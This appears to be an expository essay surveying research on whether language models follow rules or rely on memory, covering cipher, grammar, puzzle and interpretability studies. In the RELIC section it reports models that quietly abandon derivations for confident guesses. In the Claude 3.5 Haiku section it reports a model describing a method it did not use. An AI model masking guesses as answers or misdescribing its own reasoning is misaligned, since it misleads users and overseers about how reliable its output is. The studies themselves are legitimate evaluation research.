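Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that noisy rule following and memory predict opposite results for a shift cipher with a shift of 13. A decoder can move either way around the alphabet, so a shift of 25 takes only one step per letter and a shift of 13 takes the most. A noisy rule follower should therefore do worst at 13, while a model that relies on memory should do best there because 13 is the most common shift.

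GPT-4 decoded seven-letter words from shift ciphers, one letter at a time. Its accuracy generally fell towards the middle of the range of shifts, as expected if it made occasional slips, but jumped at a shift of 13. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure with numbers.

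The written steps show where familiarity came in. For each kind of word, these are the results for 100 words at a shift of 13:

| | All letters right in the written steps | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 16 | 70 |
| Nonsense words | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4 was equally accurate on both kinds of word while decoding letter by letter. The whole gap arose when it combined the letters into a final answer, where it often corrected a faulty decoding into a real word. At a shift of 4, it decoded every letter correctly for 21 of the nonsense words, then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21. In this case, the model's procedure was unreliable, and the model separately favored familiar text.

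A tester can also measure such a pull directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test that gives small models random letters and has them name the shift. The letters hide no message, so every shift fits equally well, and any consistent bias in the answers must come from the model. The tester could then check whether the model's errors on real messages lean towards the shifts it named most often.

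## Tests that keep the rule and increase the problem size

A tester can also keep the rule and make the problems larger. A procedure for adding numbers works on forty digits as well as on four, while a model that relies on remembered cases should fail when none of them apply. Delétang and colleagues did this with small networks, and the tests below do it with pretrained models. When a model fails, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the rule or has the rule but hits a performance limit.

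### Knowing a rule and applying it

Linguists have long faced the same difficulty with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that language. Performance also depends on memory, attention and chance errors, so speakers often make false starts in everyday speech even though they know the language well.

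*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. It borrows psychologists' method of removing an obstacle to performance and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists instead show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised, which reveals that they know it should fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

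Andrew Lampinen did something similar for language models in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Earlier researchers had found that people handle such sentences more reliably than language models do, but they had given only the people instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, the models did better than the people had. They also handled deeper nesting than the earlier researchers had tried on people. At least part of the original gap therefore came from how the researchers ran the test.

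### What random slips would look like

The simplest performance limit is the constant, independent error rate per step from the previous section. A model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake completes t steps with probability p^t, which is about 37% for 100 steps at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

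```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

To see whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt gives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half the runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have made no mistakes by that point in 86% of runs.

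Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers, and it fell most when they inserted many. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

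Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four additions without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Completing 2,100 steps correctly half the time corresponds to an error rate of about one step in 3,000.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a failure on a long task shouldn't count as an inability to reason. This seems right for their own task, because the prompt supplies the whole plan and the models can do every step. Their results also make p^t a poor baseline. A tester who sees accuracy fall faster than p^t can't infer that the model lacks the rule, because the error rate can rise for other reasons.

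### Strings from unfamiliar grammars

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, increased the size of a task about grammars themselves. They gave a model a randomly generated grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar can produce the string. These are some of the productions of one grammar:

```
S   -> NT5 NT2
NT5 -> NT0 NT5
NT5 -> t23
NT0 -> t24
NT0 -> t30
NT2 -> t4
```

The string `t30 t24 t24 t23 t4` is valid because `S` splits into `NT5` and `NT2`, which together produce it. `NT2` produces the final `t4`, and `NT5` produces the rest by expanding three times into `NT0` and another `NT5`. GPT-4.1 mini found this derivation by considering each possible split of the string.

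The test set has 200 grammars. Each has up to 500 productions that expand a symbol into two others, and up to 500 that turn a symbol into a piece of the final string. For every length from 1 to 50, the researchers aimed for ten valid and ten invalid strings per grammar. They generated the valid strings much as a simple fuzzer would, choosing among each symbol's productions with equal probability. They generated the invalid ones by drawing symbols at random and discarding any string the grammar could produce. They used a parser to determine the correct answers. There are so many possible grammars that a model has almost certainly never seen the one in its prompt.

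The researchers tested eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%, and valid and invalid strings count equally:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 47.9 |

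Several models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was close to chance on the largest grammars.

Some of the errors came from a bias towards one answer. GPT-4.1 classified most strings as invalid, and o3 and o4-mini were also more accurate on invalid strings than on valid ones. An incomplete search would have this effect, since a model that fails to find a derivation will answer "no". But an incomplete search can't explain the results for GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which classified nearly all the 50-symbol strings as valid.

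### From derivations to guesses

A standard way to solve the task is to try, for every stretch of the string, every place it could split in two and every production that could join the two parts. A string of 5 symbols has 20 combinations of stretch and split, and a string of 50 has 20,825. The work grows in proportion to the size of the grammar and roughly to the cube of the string's length. Petty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of steps a language model needs when it writes out its reasoning, which grows as the length to the power of 1.7, or about fiftyfold between 5 and 50 symbols.

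The number of tokens the models wrote rose slowly with string length, peaked early at about a tenth of the maximum, and then fell. A model that kept following the procedure but made random mistakes would keep writing more as the strings got longer, so the fall suggests that the models changed strategy.

Petty and colleagues checked this in the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning they could read. They had GPT-5 classify each reply as a full derivation (or a proof that none exists), a guess from surface features, or an attempt to write a program. The share of full derivations peaked at very short strings, then fell quickly as guesses replaced them, at about the lengths where token use began to drop. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83% of a sample of 62 replies. It didn't check every step of a derivation, so some of the replies it classified as derivations probably contained errors.

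Some guesses were right for bad reasons. The distilled DeepSeek model correctly rejected one string because it didn't contain the symbol `t27`, which wasn't in the grammar.

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same curve. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switch to guessing, and call the switch "quiet quitting" because the user sees only a confident yes or no. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a falling token count what the hidden reasoning contained.

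Models may have to give up on the largest problems. With 500 two-symbol productions and a string of 50 symbols, the standard method needs about ten million checks. A clever solver can skip most of them, but the rest could still be more than any of these models can write out. Failures on such problems are weak evidence about whether a model learned the rules, so smaller problems are more useful. A grammar with 50 two-symbol productions and a string of 10 symbols needs at most 8,250 checks, and a model that guesses on a problem of that size has stopped well short of its limit.

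The scores of the three smallest models are also hard to interpret because the researchers capped those models at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off their attempts. To see whether the two Gemma models had misunderstood the question, the researchers trained them on correct answers. Their accuracy didn't improve, but the answers were only "yes" or "no", with no derivations to learn from.

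Random invalid strings are easy to reject, because they are likely to contain neighbouring symbols that never appear together in a valid string. This can't explain the low scores, but a high score might come from spotting these pairs rather than applying the grammar. The released software can also make harder invalid strings by slightly altering valid ones. Some grammars can't produce ten valid strings of every length, so the valid and invalid strings differ in length overall. The researchers reduced this problem by rebalancing the two groups in their analysis.

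Models that did better on longer strings in RELIC also tended to do better on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Petty and colleagues take this as a sign that the low RELIC scores aren't only due to an odd format. The evidence is weak because it comes from only eight models, and a stronger model is usually better at almost everything.

### Puzzles with more pieces

In the best-known experiment of this type, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles and used a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. In river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent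 unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The non-reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek matched or beat the reasoning versions on small puzzles, but did worse on medium-sized ones. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy collapsed to near zero. Close to that size, the models began to reason less, as in RELIC, although they had plenty of tokens left.

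The researchers then put the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle in the prompt, but accuracy hardly changed. Finding a method therefore can't have been the main obstacle, and the models must have either not used the method or failed to carry it out.

A collapse isn't in itself evidence against random slips, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. These are the success rates that constant, independent slips would produce:

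| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

Both columns drop sharply as the number of disks increases, but the position of the first error is more informative. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about one in 40 moves, since rarer errors would be spread over all 255 moves. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The error rate per move must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzle.

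This rules out a constant error rate as the explanation, but leaves others. Sinha and colleagues found that length itself harms performance. Familiarity could also matter, because worked solutions for five disks are probably more common than those for eight. A tester could compare a model's accuracy on the same moves in both puzzles. The first 31 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are a complete five-disk solution with two of the pegs exchanged. A model that applies one procedure with a constant error rate should get them right equally often in both puzzles.

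Shojaee and colleagues also found it odd that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. In a single attempt this difference would mean little, because a model that makes one error per 100 moves on average has a 39% chance of making one within the first 50. An average over 25 attempts would vary far less, so a drop by half would be hard to explain by chance.

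Differences between puzzles are harder to explain by size. Claude could write the 31 moves for five disks but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four. River crossing with three pairs also has few possible positions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2^(2n+1) arrangements of n pairs and the boat, including unsafe ones. This gives 128 for three pairs, while eight disks on three pegs have 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of river crossing. If so, this result belongs with the familiarity gaps in the previous section.

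### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in the original test and described it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. The test included river-crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people, and marked models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from their revised version but maintain that their conclusion stands, since most of the models were already failing at three pairs.

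Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failures. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

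The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and so on until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. Nobody is separated from their own agent at any point. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to search for a solution. Size can therefore be a misleading measure of difficulty. A correct 197-move answer is good evidence that a model has a repeatable procedure, but weak evidence that it could find one when no simple pattern exists.

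Lawsen's other main objection is that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and the revised experiment goes no higher than 12. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen replies that models stop well before they reach the limit. Stopping early might explain incomplete lists, but it can't explain illegal moves in the middle of one.

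*BeyondBench* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It went on writing invalid moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished, though the puzzle needs 127. A six-disk puzzle takes exactly 63 moves, but the match may be a coincidence.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token sampling caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always output its most probable next token. It failed completely at eight disks, compared with 18% correct under normal sampling.

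Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks. They reasonably conclude that output length wasn't the whole explanation, but the test doesn't rule out slips, because all 255 moves still had to be right. They then had two copies of the model take turns, which did worse, struggling from four disks on. In most attempts, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

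A limit of eight disks and 64,000 tokens would be generous for a test of rule competence. A model that fails within it doesn't have a reliable procedure, even if it can describe one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's 2,100 additions show how quickly such limits can change.

### Letting the model write a program

Lawsen also asked several of the models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. Lawsen takes this as a sign that the models understand the solution and fail only at writing out the moves.

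Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They compare the models to students who want to use software in an exam on integrating by hand. The comparison fits if the tester wants to know what a model can do unaided. But people who use a model usually care whether the whole system gets the answer, and a model that writes a correct program and runs it has a procedure that works at any practical size.

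If the model may run code, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi no longer tests much, because the same program solves the puzzle with three disks or 15. The tester would have to change the puzzle in a way that textbooks don't cover, for example by starting from a random legal position and forbidding a few particular moves. A short search program can still compute the right answer, but the model can no longer rely on a memorised solution.

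## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently. Suppose one model evaluates `---4` by flipping the sign once for each minus, while another has a separate stored response for each run of up to nine minus signs. A tester who could see the stored responses would know that the second model will have trouble with a run of ten, without having to generate one by chance.

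Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this kind of evidence by studying a network's weights and its activity on particular inputs to try to work out how it computes its outputs.

### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest case of a general procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

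The trained network treats each number as an angle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past a full circle takes care of the remainder. The network scores each candidate answer c to the sum a + b roughly like this, with its own weight for each of five frequencies k:

```
score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b - c) / 113)   for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate right from wrong, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

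This formula, with fitted weights, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

Nanda and colleagues could test every remaining pair, so they didn't need internal evidence to know that the network was accurate. Their result matters more because it shows that training can replace memorised cases with a procedure. The procedure developed gradually while the memorised answers were still present, and a penalty on large weights later removed those answers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

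### Traces of a derivation tree

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of the derivation tree inside their grammar-trained transformers, which never saw the tree in training. They trained a probe, a simple function that reads a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to identify which grammar symbol each part of the string came from. On the hardest grammar, the probe was 100% accurate for symbols just above the string and 86% accurate for those near the root. On an untrained network, the corresponding scores were 71% and 69%.

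The attention pattern, which controls how information moves between positions, also followed the tree. Positions at the end of one grammatical unit drew heavily on the ends of neighbouring units. The standard parsing method also joins neighbouring stretches of the string, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the networks do something like this. They concede that such a parser has too many possible versions for them to identify a specific one.

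A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The evidence for a parsing procedure is therefore weaker than the evidence for addition on a circle, where removing the proposed mechanism destroyed the network's performance.

### Partial patterns in a language model

Pretrained language models seem to do arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them on prompts such as `226 - 68 =`, with numbers up to 300. In their main subject, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, each of these numbers is a single token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately.

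To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a prompt and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as `21 + 17 =`. If this greatly changed the probabilities of the two answers, the component was important. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model built up the answer. Together these heads and neurons accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on prompts the model got right. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed.

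The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern:

| Kind of pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digits | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equality | The two numbers are the same |

An automatic procedure that required a 60% overlap matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. Each pattern supports many answers, but a few together can single one out. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that fits all three patterns.

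Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fitted the pattern, and did less damage on other prompts. In another experiment, the researchers identified the patterns that applied to a prompt and removed the neurons that best matched those patterns. This did far more harm than removing the same number of neurons with irrelevant patterns.

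These removals are good evidence that the patterns contribute to the answer. They are weaker evidence that the patterns are the whole mechanism, since the researchers picked the categories by eye and could have missed some organisation among the neurons. Their account also does little so far to predict which prompts will fail. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, although together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

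### A rough estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path combines the last digits, 6 and 9, and computes the sum's last digit, 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than five away from the true sum is enough to pick out 95.

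The last-digit component also works outside plain sums. For example, it was active when the model used a journal's founding date and the volume number, 36, to predict that an article was published in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This reuse is hard to explain if the model only memorised whole sums.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. They traced the answer again and found the same two paths. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

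### Do enough patterns make a rule?

Nikankin and colleagues think Llama 3 does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a genuine algorithm. An algorithm would be right every time, but Llama 3 was right on 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Heuristics also work only for numbers that training prepared the model for, while carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

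The argument for the opposite answer is that the patterns can reflect how addition works. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a neuron that tracks it isn't relying on an accident of the training data, unlike a model that treats every run of minus signs as one minus. School addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. If the patterns together give the right answer for every input within the stated limits, they form a procedure for the task, even if it is an untidy one.

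In principle, the second answer is better by the definition of rule competence. In practice, Llama 3 falls short of that standard on multiplication, getting about one product in six wrong even with small numbers. Letting the model write out its working might reduce the errors, but it would test a different procedure.

Generated inputs can show whether a model's patterns have gaps and whether the proposed mechanism is right. Omitting a carry makes an answer ten too low, and can happen only when the sum needs a carry. In the two-path method, a bad estimate can make the answer ten too low or ten too high, even in a sum like 31 + 44, which needs no carry. A tester could generate thousands of sums with and without carries, matched for size, and count how many answers are ten too low and how many are ten too high.

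For Llama 3, the tester could measure how strongly the neurons support the right answer to each new sum, then compare strongly and weakly supported sums of equal size. If the patterns produce the answers, the model should get the weakly supported sums wrong more often. Results on much larger numbers would be harder to interpret, because Llama 3 splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

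### Treating equivalent histories alike

Some tasks require a model to keep track of a state, such as a position on a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for tasks that a finite-state machine can describe. The tests use only the model's outputs to assess how it represents the state internally. The model should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and when two histories lead to different states, the continuations it allows should reflect the differences between those states.

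The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their map. Some models saw only shortest routes, some saw shortest routes under randomly altered distances, and some saw random routes. All figures are percentages:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the position | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes with 10% detours |
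|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one. Without these detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The probe could read the position from inside the network in most cases, but two of the models couldn't recover from a few unexpected turns, so having that information wasn't enough for them to handle detours.

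The measure of equal treatment is strict because a single mismatch fails a pair of histories. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each turn a probability above 1%. The model trained on random routes failed half the pairs but handled detours almost perfectly, so some of these failures have little practical effect.

However, random errors don't explain the incoherence. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from that model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

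Later work searches for failures more deliberately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models trained on board games against opponents that choose legal moves to expose errors. Against most of the models, at least one opponent exposed an error nearly every time across 1,000 different openings. Changing the training objective may help a little. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that, on the taxi data, one alternative objective raised the share of equivalent histories with identical continuations from 65% to 71%.

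### What a model carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the underlying state when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

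The transformer may still have had a rule for predicting orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately without a theory of force, and a network might do the same. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the problem lies in what transformers assume by default. Transformers learned the Newtonian model once they were built with some general assumptions, such as that nearby positions should have similar internal representations and that recent positions matter most.

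Vafa and his co-authors found something similar in Othello, a board game. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves. Such a board is enough for choosing a legal move, but not for working out which player has more pieces.

### How far these methods reach

Tracing a mechanism in a large model is still difficult. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also traced a simplified replacement for the model, so they had to check their conclusions by intervening in the original. Finding two paths for 36 + 59 doesn't show that the model adds every pair of numbers that way.

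In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity to predict whether its answers would be correct. On inputs unlike those used to build the predictor, features that played a causal role in the answer predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their role. A tester with only partial knowledge of the mechanism could use such a predictor to choose which generated inputs to run first.

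Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team, including Nanda, described shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic and noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the cipher experiments, the written steps showed where GPT-4 went wrong, but a tester can learn less from them with a model like Mythos 5.2.
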